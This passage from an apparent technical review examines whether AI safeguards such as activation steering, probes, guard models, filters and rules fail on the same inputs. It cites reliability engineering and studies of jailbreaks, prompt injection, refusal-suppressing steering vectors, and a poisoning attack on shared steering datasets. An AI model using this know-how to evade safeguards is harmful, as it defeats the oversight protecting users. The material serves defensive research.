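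Redundancy still helped a great deal. Groups of three programs that decided by majority vote failed on an average of about 40 inputs per million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about 1 per million. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group.

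Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. They argued that the student programmers in the experiment had worked too casually, that the programs were small and poorly tested, and that more disciplined development gave different results. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They found no evidence that the main UCLA study cited against them had tested independence, and where earlier UCLA studies had published failure rates, the programs were less reliable than those in their own experiment. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had also rejected independence after testing 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured. Knight and Leveson accepted that their result concerned one small application. They had never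 said that N-version programming was useless, only that nobody should calculate its reliability by assuming independence.

AI-written programs also tend to fail together. In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents from five vendors, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance test. The Shape of Code reports 426 shared failures for the Pascal programs, against 6 expected if the programs failed independently. The figures were 424 against 57 for Python and 424 against 6 for Rust.

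### Choosing safeguards that fail on different demands

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same population, so an input that is hard for one is, on average, equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989) let the two differ. In their model, each method of writing programs has its own difficulty function, and the variance of θ becomes a covariance:

J = (average of θA)·(average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

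Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the pair does better than it would if their failures were independent.

This model suits a filter and a steering vector better because they are built differently. In the earlier example, the covariance was 0.018, the gap between 2.5% and 4.3%. Suppose instead that steering fails on 55% of easy demands and only 5% of hard ones. It still fails on 50% overall, but the joint miss rate falls from 4.3% to 0.7%, and steering removes 86% of the filter's misses instead of 14%.

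Engineers try to achieve something like this through forced diversity, such as requiring teams to use different programming languages or test methods, but they seldom know in advance which inputs each method will make difficult. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between methods for two data sets. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived, and in 2001 they saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

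Choosing safeguards to combine means weighing how differently they fail against how reliable each one is. According to Littlewood and colleagues, two mediocre methods that fail on different inputs can make a better pair than the two best methods, but a very different method can be so unreliable that using the best method twice works better. This suggests choosing the steering vector and multiplier by how well they work on inputs the filter misses, because a vector that looks mediocre on the whole test set could be the best one to add, and then checking the choice on new misses.

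Airbus was similarly cautious about software diversity. It put separately developed programs in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340, but this safeguard received no credit when the aircraft were certified. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication was itself an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

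### The beta factor

Engineers often have no data on individual demands and use a cruder method, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. The factor β is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the redundant components at once. For two identical components that each fail with probability p, the joint failure rate is roughly

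J = β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

The first term covers common-cause failures, and the second covers independent failures that coincide. Suppose a developer runs two filters of the same design, each with a miss rate of 5%. If their failures were independent, the joint miss rate would be 0.25%. If β is 10%, the joint rate is 0.70%, and common causes account for most of it. A third filter of the same design would lower the rate only to 0.51%.

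Engineers can estimate β from failure records, expert judgement or a checklist. One checklist, in the safety standard IEC 61508, produces values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that carry out the safety action, such as valves. Critics find its scores rather arbitrary. Software may need much higher values, because copies of the same program contain the same defects. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapted a hardware checklist to the software of nuclear plant control systems and allowed β to go as high as 99.9%.

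The model works badly for a filter and a steering vector because it assumes that the components have the same failure rate. In the example with hard demands, the two safeguards share 43 failures. That is 86% of the filter's misses but only 8.6% of steering's failures, so quoting only the second figure would make the pair look almost independent. Rausand and Lundteigen describe using the geometric mean of the two rates as a workaround, but warn that this can be unrealistic when the rates differ greatly. Here the geometric mean is 15.8%. With β at 100%, that would also be the model's joint miss rate, which is impossible because the filter alone misses only 5%.

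The thinking behind the model is more useful than its formula. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, separates the root cause, which explains why one item fails, from the coupling factor, which explains why others fail with it. If solids plug a pipe connection that two pressure sensors share, the plug is the root cause and the shared connection is the coupling factor. A filter and a steering vector might both fail on a request in Welsh because the developer built both from English examples. Adding Welsh examples to just one of them would help keep them from failing together.

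### Applying the models to steering

Much of this work applies to steering, because Littlewood and colleagues were modelling systematic failures and steering failures are mostly systematic. Their main example, a nuclear reactor's protection system, is also closer to a filter and a steering vector than N-version programming is. Two channels monitor the plant and either can shut it down, so the system fails only if both channels fail.

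Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs drawn from a single population fail together at least as often as independence predicts. Their result does not apply to a filter and a steering vector, which do not come from a single population. The two safeguards' failures could be negatively correlated, and only measurement can show whether they are.

Steering also changes the text that the output filter reads, whereas two reactor channels can run without disturbing each other. If that changes the filter's miss rate, separate tests no longer give the right p1. The formula also covers only demands, so it omits any reversal that turns a harmless request into a harmful answer. In the example, steering removes 7 of the filter's misses. If it also produced 140 new harmful answers and the filter missed 5% of them, those 7 new misses would cancel the gain.

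Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, but attackers who want harmful answers look for inputs that work. Suppose they raise the share of hard demands from 10% to 50%. The filter then misses 21% of demands, steering fails on 70%, and both fail on 19.7%. Steering now removes only 6% of the filter's misses, although neither safeguard has changed. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that probability models still make sense for security and that some basic insights from reliability apply there. That seems right for the effect of difficulty, but a joint miss rate measured on one mix of demands may not hold for long once attackers respond.

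AI developers can measure how often their safeguards fail together more easily than the engineers who first studied the problem could. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) concluded that no experiment could justify assuming independent failures at the level of reliability that safety-critical aircraft software requires. Miss rates of 5% and 50% are far easier to measure, because failures turn up within a few dozen tests. A developer can run the filter and steering together on the same inputs and count how many get past both.

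## Do steering and other safeguards fail on the same inputs?

No published study appears to have counted how often steering and another safeguard fail on the same input. Two studies from 2026 measured shared failures among other safeguards, including probes, guard models and fixed rules. A third tested steering and several alternatives separately against the same attacks. Their results and how each safeguard works give some idea of where steering is likely to fail on the same inputs as other safeguards.

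### Seven safeguards under attack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on two small open-weight chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b. None of the safeguards was a steering intervention, though the two probes were the most similar to one.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests, which they call behaviours, from a public benchmark. An automated search reworded each request to get past whichever safeguard was in place. They ran this search three times with each safeguard and three times with none. They also ran a much smaller search in which a language model did the rewording. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on Vicuna.

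| Safeguard | How it works | Main search | Smaller search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Token check | Blocks text with unusual surface features | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the start of processing | 75% | 21% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through | 73% | 21% |
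| Refusal prompt | System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Altered copies | Runs the prompt several times with some characters changed and takes a vote | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | Separate model that classifies prompts and responses | 3% | 19% |

Only the guard model made much difference to the main search's success rate. With five of the others, the rate was about the same as with no safeguard. The searches against a safeguard had a head start, so the 75% success rates against two of the safeguards don't show that those safeguards helped the attacker.

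The guard model let through 3% of attacks from the main search but 19% from the smaller one, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts. The main search produced prompts that still looked like attacks, while the language model used in the smaller search often made the request itself look harmless. Testing with the main search alone would have understated how often the guard model can fail.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "these two safeguards fail together" can mean three things. An attacker may be able to get the same behaviour past each safeguard, with a different prompt for each. A single prompt may get past both. Or an attack may succeed against a system that combines the two.

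Suppose an attacker requests weapon instructions with two prompts. A fluent one gets past the likelihood filter, and a disguised but oddly worded one gets past the guard model. The attacker can evade each safeguard separately, but if the guard model would stop the fluent prompt and the filter would stop the odd one, neither prompt gets past both. The joint miss rate J counts only prompts that get past both, so it can't be calculated from separate attacks on each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their study described safeguards as failing on the same inputs when the inputs were different.

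### Agreement with no safeguard in place

When the search attacked each safeguard separately, most of them failed on many of the same behaviours. Across the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model, the correlation φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Taken alone, these figures suggest the safeguards share weaknesses.

The researchers then compared the three searches that had faced no safeguard and found an average φ of 0.620 between them, even though no safeguard's weaknesses could explain that agreement. Only five of the 15 pairs scored higher, by at most 0.026, while the three values behind the average differed by up to 0.094. The experiment therefore could not distinguish agreement between two different safeguards from agreement between two runs of the same attack.

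Most of the agreement between safeguards arose because some behaviours are easy to get out of a model and others are hard, whatever protects it. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each behaviour succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. In a statistical model that gave each behaviour its own difficulty, difficulty accounted for 83% of the agreement. Eckhardt and Lee predicted this effect for software.

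On Llama-2, accounting for difficulty removed only 34% of the association. Attacks on that model succeeded for about 15 behaviours in 100, which is too few for a stable comparison, and the correlation between repeated attacks ranged from 0.171 to 0.504. Grading errors could also distort such figures, because the automated grader sometimes gave different verdicts on the same response. Replacing the grader's labels with a human's on about a quarter of the results did not change the conclusion for Vicuna.

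Suppose a developer attacks steering and a probe separately and finds that their failures have a correlation of 0.6. This tells the developer little, because the results of the same attacks might be just as correlated with both safeguards switched off. If the correlation arises because some inputs are harder to defend against, it still belongs in the risk estimate, since harmful answers still get through. But it gives no reason to think that replacing the probe with a different kind of safeguard would help.

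### Testing safeguards on the same prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested every safeguard on 800 of the finished prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so their correlation of exactly 1 shows only that both did no better than having no safeguard. The token check blocked 7, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard model 786. The researchers had set the thresholds of the filters and probes to block only about 1% of ordinary instructions, and at that setting these safeguards missed most of the attacks.

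On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but prevented few successful attacks, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. The attacks that succeeded with the probe were almost the same as those that succeeded without it (φ = 0.965). A test could overstate steering's protection in the same way if it counts every refusal as a success, including refusals the model would have given without steering. Also running the prompts with no safeguard shows which ones would have failed anyway.

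### Testing the assembled stack

The full stack let through 2.3% of attacks, and the guard model alone let through 3%. That difference is too small to show whether the other six added anything. Testing those six without the guard model was more informative.

| Estimate for the six safeguards without the guard model | Attacks that succeed |
| --- | --- |
| Multiplying the six separate rates | 14% |
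| Counting behaviours on which all six failed separately | 47% |
| Attacking the assembled stack | 57% |
| Best single safeguard | 65% |

Stacking safeguards helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests had predicted, and multiplying their results gave an estimate that was off by a factor of four. None of the four pairs tested let through fewer attacks than its stronger safeguard alone. On Llama-2, the stack of six safeguards let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

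The error for harmless requests was just as large. With no safeguard, Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of the prompts were refused at least once. The combined safeguards refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these extra refusals to the refusal prompt and the altered copies, which both change what the model generates. Together, these two safeguards cause refusals that neither causes alone, and other safeguards then act on the changed output.

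Steering also changes what the model generates, so testing it separately could mislead in similar ways. The study covered single requests to small, old models. It provides little evidence about safeguards that rarely fail, because measuring a correlation between failures requires some failures.

### Fixed rules and model judges

Chenglin Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* tests five safeguards for AI agents, which can do damage by deleting files or sending out passwords. The test set contained 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that each look for a pattern in the action's text. The other four were language models that judged each action. No attacker adapted the actions to get past the safeguards.

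| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The rules and the judge missed about as many of the same actions as they would if their errors were independent. The two judges missed almost five times as many of the same actions as independent errors would predict. Pairing judges from different companies helped only slightly at best.

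Yang expresses such results as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate, if each had the average miss rate of the real ones:

n = ln J / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the two judges, g is 10.5%. Two independent layers with that miss rate would together miss 1.1% of the actions. The judges together missed 5.2%, which gives n = 1.32, so the second judge added about as much protection as a third of an independent layer. For the rules and the judge, n is 2.06.

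The value of n can be misleading when one safeguard is much weaker than the other, as steering may be. If steering fails on 50% of demands, including all of the 5% that the earlier filter misses, it adds nothing. Yet J is 5% and g is 15.8%, so n is 1.62. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible n, which occurs when the failures overlap completely, beside each result. For the filter and steering, the useful range is only 1.62 to 2.

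The result for rules is encouraging but provisional. Yang's planned test did not establish independence, mainly because there were too few joint misses to rule out a moderate association. The rules' developers had also adjusted them using two of the three sets of actions. On the third, which covers areas such as cloud services and databases, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked. On an outside collection of risky code, where every safeguard missed most cases, the rule-and-judge pairs' misses fell about midway between complete overlap and independence.

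### Accuracy and added value

Making one safeguard more accurate did not always improve the stack. Yang tested an extra pack of rules for cloud services, which caught 19 more actions and cut the rules' miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. But the pack caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Almost all of the 19 were actions that all four judges had already caught.

By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions but caught two that one group of judges had missed. Yang also tried all four groups of three judges, adding either the rules or the remaining judge to each. The rules caught 31 of the groups' misses in total and the extra judge caught 21, although the rules were less accurate than most of the judges.

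Steering could have the same problem as the cloud rules. A developer might make it considerably more effective and still gain no safety, because the improvement came on prompts that the other safeguards already handled.

### How the count of "review" verdicts changed the results

The judges in Yang's study could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or send it to a human for review. One judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review. If review counts as a catch, this judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions and was the most accurate of the four. Counting review as a miss raises its miss rate to an ordinary 9.8%.

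Yang reports that counting review as a miss instead of a catch reversed five conclusions, though "reversed" is a strong word for several that changed only in size. All five changes went against the judge that deferred most often. Its accuracy fell, and its correlation with the other judges rose from between 0.15 and 0.25 to at least 0.33. Adding it to the other three judges produced 13 more catches instead of 21, and the apparent advantage of using a judge from a different company halved. The fifth change was in a comparison, on one set of actions, between pairs that included the rules and pairs of judges. The pairs with the rules had a significant advantage in 6 of 12 comparisons when review counted as a catch, and in all 12 when it counted as a miss.

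Review counts as a catch only if a person looks at the action before it goes ahead, and Yang had no data on that. Researchers testing steering must also decide how to count an answer that gives a warning and then half of the requested instructions. Counting it as safe would raise steering's measured efficacy and could make steering look more independent of the other safeguards than it is.

### Conditions that defeat several techniques

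Dung and Mai reason about future conditions that could make several alignment techniques fail at once, whereas experiments can only count failures that have already happened. They compare seven techniques against seven conditions. Representation engineering, a family of methods that find and change a model's internal representations of concepts, is the closest of the seven to steering.

Their table marks representation engineering as vulnerable to two of the conditions. One is deceptive alignment (a model pretending to share its developers' goals) that appears early in training. The other is dangerous generalisation, where a model behaves well in situations like those in its training and badly elsewhere. Their discussion mentions only deceptive alignment.

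Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training chat models to behave well, is vulnerable to both of these conditions and to three more. It may fail when AI becomes too capable for people to judge its work, or when checking an answer is no easier than producing it. It also doesn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. If the table is right, steering could still help in the three additional conditions, but it would add little protection against a deceptive model, a case where the training would also fail.

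Dung and Mai suggest combining representation engineering with debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In their table, the only condition that clearly threatens both is dangerous generalisation. They call the analysis exploratory, and its favourable marks for representation engineering may be too generous. They argue that representation engineering should work on very capable models because it finds the circuits that drive a behaviour, but Tan and Braun's results show that a vector's effect can reverse on ordinary questions even in a small model. Two techniques vulnerable to the same condition may also fail on different prompts, so the table can help researchers choose which pairs to test, but it can't give them a joint miss rate.

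### What steering shares with each safeguard

The comparisons in this table are inferences from how the safeguards work. No experiment has confirmed them for steering.

| Safeguard | What it may share with steering | Where both might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the same model | Activations, training examples, sometimes the same direction | Requests that the model does not represent as harmful |
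| The model's own refusal | Activations, the refusal direction and all later layers | Disguised requests that the model does not recognise |
| Guard model | Training examples, perhaps the same base model | Disguises or languages missing from the examples |
| Output filter | Training examples, and the steered model's text | Harmful answers that look ordinary |
| Permission limit or fixed rule | Little except the developer's idea of what is harmful | Harms that the developer did not think of |

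Two safeguards that act at different points can still fail on the same inputs. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sorts defences by stage, from training through input guards to output guards. A probe that screens prompts and a vector that steers the answer would fall into different stages, even if a developer made both from the same 128 harmful prompts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a more useful checklist for AI systems that write and test software. It covers training data, the underlying model, the training procedure, the surrounding tools, the method of checking and the standard applied. Switching vendors may change the model and the training procedure but leave much of the data the same.

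Of the other safeguards, a probe on the steered model has the most in common with steering. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defends against instructions hidden in images, video and audio. It trains a probe to tell whether a model is following the user or the hidden instruction, then steers along the direction given by the probe's weights. If the training examples lack some kind of attack, both the probe and the steering could work less well against it. ARGUS also steers only when a detector switches steering on, so it doesn't steer against any attack the detector misses.

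Steering and other safeguards can also fail together because of the model itself. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering failed most often on prompts whose activations pointed away from the steering direction, and interprets this as a sign that the model does not encode the concept for those prompts. A probe that reads the same direction would probably fail to detect the concept there too.

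But a probe could also work on inputs where steering along the same direction fails. *CounterSteer* describes a direction that cleanly separated attacks from other text but had almost no effect when used for steering. Attacks succeeded 29.9% of the time with this steering and 30.3% without it.

The same paper suggests a way to make a probe and steering fail on different inputs. In one kind of attack, the agent takes a legitimate action but uses a detail chosen by the attacker, such as the recipient of an email. Probes on the model's activations as it read the attacker's text were little better than chance at predicting whether the agent would comply, and steering at that point was only partly effective. Probes on the activations as the model wrote the detail scored 0.82 to 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but steering at that point had no detectable effect. A developer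 might therefore do best to steer while the model reads the attacker's text and probe while it writes the detail.

Using a different direction for the probe may also help. Lu, Zeng and colleagues trained more probes at right angles to the first, and in every medium at least two were more than 95% accurate. These probes still learned from the same examples, so they would not fix a gap in the data.

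Refusal steering works through the same later layers as the model's own refusal, so both could fail if a disguised prompt or a change to the model disrupts those layers. They probably don't fail on all the same inputs, because an operator can add the steering vector to every prompt, including harmful ones that the model doesn't recognise as harmful. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors partly align with the refusal direction, so steering for other traits can also affect refusal.

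A separate guard model doesn't read the steered model's activations, so a fault in those activations cannot directly defeat it. But it may have been trained on similar examples, and the same disguised requests may be difficult for it. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest that shared difficulty alone could produce a large correlation between the two safeguards' failures. Training the guard model on new data would therefore reduce the overlap in examples, but the same requests could still be difficult for both.

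**Permission limits and fixed rules.** If an agent's account can't send more than $100, the limit holds whatever the agent's activations are, so this kind of limit is the best candidate for a safeguard that fails independently of steering. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a stack of defences that relied on the model leaked information in 23 of 5,000 attacks, while the same stack with an output filter outside the model leaked in none. But a rule protects only against what it covers. A $100 limit on an agent doesn't stop it from revealing a password, and Yang's rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions in an area that their developers had not targeted.

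### Steering and a filter on the same attacks

*CounterSteer* comes closest to measuring this overlap directly. It reports results on the same 180 prompt injections for steering and several other defences, including PromptGuard-2, a small classifier that removes suspicious text. The paper does not report how many attacks got past both steering and PromptGuard-2, but it separates the attacks by whether the user had told the agent to follow instructions in the material it retrieved. For one model, the published rates imply the following counts.

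| Did the user delegate authority to the material? | Attacks that succeed with no defence | Get past the filter | Get past steering | Get past both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 59 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | 26 | 15 | 16 | 5 to 15 |
| Total | 85 | 36 | 16 | 5 to 15 |

The last column assumes that neither defence caused new failures or affected the other. On that assumption, steering would have stopped between 21 and 31 of the filter's 36 misses, or 58% to 86%. Multiplying the overall miss rates gives an estimate of about 7 joint misses, while multiplying within each group and adding the results gives about 9. The filter and steering clearly have different weaknesses, but delegated authority is a problem for both. When a user has asked the agent to follow a document, a classifier can mistake obeying it for normal behaviour, and according to the paper the internal signal that steering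 suppresses is weak or absent.

This is better evidence for combining steering with a filter than an argument based on how they are designed, but the attacks were fixed in advance, the two defences ran separately, and the counts above come from one model. A filter that deletes part of a document changes the text that steering acts on, so the two together might do better or worse than the table suggests.

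Attacks that adapted to the defence exposed a wider shared weakness. The researchers tried 24 wordings in each of 18 cases where the attacker tries to change a detail of a legitimate action. At least one wording got past steering in 13 cases, past a defence that prunes the model's stored record of the text in 17, and past a prompt-level defence in all 18. Steering therefore shared at least 12 vulnerable cases with the pruning defence and all 13 with the prompt-level one. But the attacks also succeeded in all 18 cases with no defence, and different wordings may have succeeded against each defence. As with Alotaibi and Ahmed's separate attacks, the overlap shows that the same cases were vulnerable, but not that the same prompt would get past two defences used together.

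Only a model with further training resisted these attacks. It failed in 1 of 18 cases, but its training had included the same kinds of wording. *CounterSteer* recommends adding a rule outside the model for deployments where such details matter most. The rule would accept a detail only if it came from the user or from a source the user named. It shares almost nothing with steering, but *CounterSteer* did not test the two together.

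## Can steering weaken the other safeguards?

Steering often weakens another safeguard, the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, though the calculations so far have mostly assumed that it leaves the other safeguards unchanged. In four studies from 2026, researchers steered chat models for purposes other than preventing harm, and some of the vectors made the models much easier to misuse. None of the studies tested a vector designed to make a model refuse, so the results apply only partly to steering as a safeguard.

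### Steering a model to refuse less

Safety-trained models often refuse harmless requests, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play, and steering can reduce these refusals. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) made a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a helpful reply and a refusal. They added the vector to three chat models and tested the models on 400 harmful requests. On Llama-3-8B, needless refusals fell from 2% to 0%, but harmful answers rose from 2% to 38.5%.

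A second vector made the models more likely to answer in JSON, a format for structured data. It was built from pairs of requests that differed only in whether they asked for JSON, which had nothing to do with refusal, yet it raised the rate of harmful answers on Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%. An automated attack that keeps rewriting a request succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama-2-7B, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The attack could only send prompts and read answers.

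Steering probably weakens refusals at the start of the response. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the models' word probabilities most in the first few tokens, where a model usually begins either to refuse or to answer. A model that has started to answer tends to continue. This would explain why even a formatting vector can weaken refusals, since a JSON answer opens with a bracket instead of the apology that often begins a refusal.

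An output filter then has more harmful answers to catch. If it still misses 5% of them, steering Llama-3-8B raises the share of harmful requests that get past both the model and the filter from 0.1% to 1.9%.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé compared five steering methods for reducing needless refusal. They sent harmful requests to four models, first plainly and then with jailbreak prompts in front, using 25 jailbreaks on 100 requests. A guard model scored the answers for harm, and the safety score is 1 minus the harm score. The unsteered Llama-8B scored 0.97 for safety on plain requests and 0.55 on jailbreaks.

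| How the method finds its direction | Change on plain requests | Change on jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between average activations | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Weights of a trained probe | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Training the vector to make good answers likely | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| Combining a probe with that training | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Separating needless refusal from genuine refusal | −0.03 | −0.25 |

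Four of the five methods changed the score on plain requests by 0.04 or less, but every method made the model much less safe under jailbreaks. A developer who tested only plain requests would therefore miss most of the damage. The other three models' scores fell by 0.05 to 0.18 under jailbreaks.

Goyal and Daumé plotted the models' activations and found that harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak lay close to harmless ones. A vector that makes a model more willing to answer requests that look harmless will therefore make it more willing to answer harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so they illustrate this explanation but don't prove it.

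### Steering for unrelated traits

Li, Fastowski and colleagues ran a broader test in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They made mean-difference vectors for nine traits, including self-awareness, openness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and added them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, both unaltered and in two simple jailbreak templates. One template required the model to begin its answer with a compliant sentence, and the other banned apologies and words such as "cannot".

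Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak template, the changes were usually under 15 points. The effect was hard to predict from the trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AIs or towards opposing LGBTQ rights made them less successful.

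The vector's overlap with the refusal direction was a much better guide. Li, Fastowski and colleagues measured the overlap as cosine similarity and fitted a straight line for each model, with only nine vectors per line. With the template that dictates the first sentence, overlap explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B. On plain requests and with the other template, it explained between 61% and 98% in all six models, so the exception may be specific to that one template.

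On Qwen 32B, the line implies that a vector with a cosine similarity of −0.1 to the refusal direction raises attack success by about 19 points more per unit of the multiplier than a vector at right angles to it. On Llama 7B, the figure is about 4 points. Li, Fastowski and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive. Part of the difference may arise because they did not scale the vectors to a common length, and a longer vector changes the activations more at the same multiplier.

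Overlap with refusal can't be the whole explanation, because steering in random directions also makes models comply with harmful requests. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 random directions on each of three models, using the same 100 harmful requests. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. With steering, Llama-3.1-8B complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%, averaged over all directions and requests. The steering vectors were large, half to three-quarters of the length of a typical activation, but Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point.

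Korznikov and colleagues also tested 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features that people can often name. These did about as much damage as random directions. Of these features, 817 made Llama comply with at least one of the 100 harmful requests, but the worst feature worked on only 35. One of the most damaging features corresponded to verbs such as "might" and "could". A feature that worked on one category of request often failed on others, so a developer can't show that a vector is safe by testing it on a few harmful prompts.

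The 30 most damaging features had almost no overlap with the refusal direction (average cosine similarity 0.027). The two studies could both be right if any large push can disturb the computation that leads to a refusal, and overlap with the refusal direction makes some vectors much more damaging than others.

### Repairing the vector

If overlap with the refusal direction causes some of the damage, an obvious remedy is to remove it before steering:

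v′ = v − (v·r)r

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and v·r measures how far v points along it. For example, if v is (−1, 3) and r is (1, 0), then v·r is −1 and v′ is (0, 3). The adjusted vector v′ no longer pushes against refusal, but the rest of v is unchanged.

The remedy helped less than the strong correlation might suggest. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that it shrank the average change in attack success by 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Overlap can predict the damage well without causing most of it. A vector that opposes the refusal direction may also oppose other directions involved in refusal, which the remedy does not address. Later layers may also rebuild the component that the remedy removed. The last method in the table from Goyal and Daumé includes a version of the same remedy, and it still lost 0.25 under jailbreaks.

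Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, got better results by learning which direction to remove. Their method searches for a direction whose removal makes the steered model refuse harmful requests again. The removal must leave the intended effect of steering nearly the same and must not increase refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average attack success rate over three traits and seven conditions, from plain requests to automated attacks.

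| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

On the two Qwen models, attacks succeeded less often with the repaired vectors than with no steering. The repaired vectors also kept between 88% (Qwen 14B) and 113% (Llama 8B) of the intended effect. Refusals of borderline harmless requests rose by at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate. The limits kept this increase small. In a test on Llama 8B, removing the limit on needless refusals raised them by 13 points, and removing both limits raised them by 50.

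The repair takes about 90 minutes on a powerful graphics processor for a model of this size, compared with a few minutes to make the original vector. A developer has to repeat it for each vector, because the directions learned for different traits only partly overlap. Even after the repair, attacks on Llama 8B succeeded 8.3% of the time for the worst combination of trait and attack, compared with 4.7% in the worst case without steering.

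An easier remedy is to add harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the examples used to produce the vector. When Xiong and colleagues did this for compliance steering on Llama-3-8B, harmful answers fell from 36% to 5%, close to the unsteered 4%. Under the automated attack, they fell from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% without steering. Goyal and Daumé had less success with the same idea. In the four methods where they could compare, Llama-8B lost 0.27 to 0.32 under jailbreaks without the extra examples and 0.19 to 0.30 with them. How well the remedy works may therefore depend on the method or the model, so developers would have to check it each time.

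Xiong and colleagues recommend attacking the steered model before release, and again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. Vectors from outside sources need extra care. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) shows that an attacker can alter a shared dataset for an innocuous trait, such as bullet-point formatting, so that the resulting vector suppresses refusals.

### Does steering towards safety do the same damage?

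A refusal vector pushes in the opposite direction from the vectors that did the most damage in the trait study. In that study, the vectors aligned with the refusal direction made attacks less successful, and the one tested on harmless requests made the models refuse many more of them. The main side effect to expect from refusal steering is therefore needless refusal, not misuse. Refusal steering could still cause harmful answers on inputs where its effect reverses, or if it is strong enough to disrupt the model as random directions do.

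There is little direct evidence on whether steering weakens other safeguards. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on 18 datasets to see how steering one behaviour affects others. It left out steering towards refusal because earlier work had found that this makes models refuse everything, and because the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, which left little room for improvement. Lu and colleagues' activation capping is more encouraging, since it halved the success of strong jailbreaks. It also leaves many activations unchanged, which should limit side effects.

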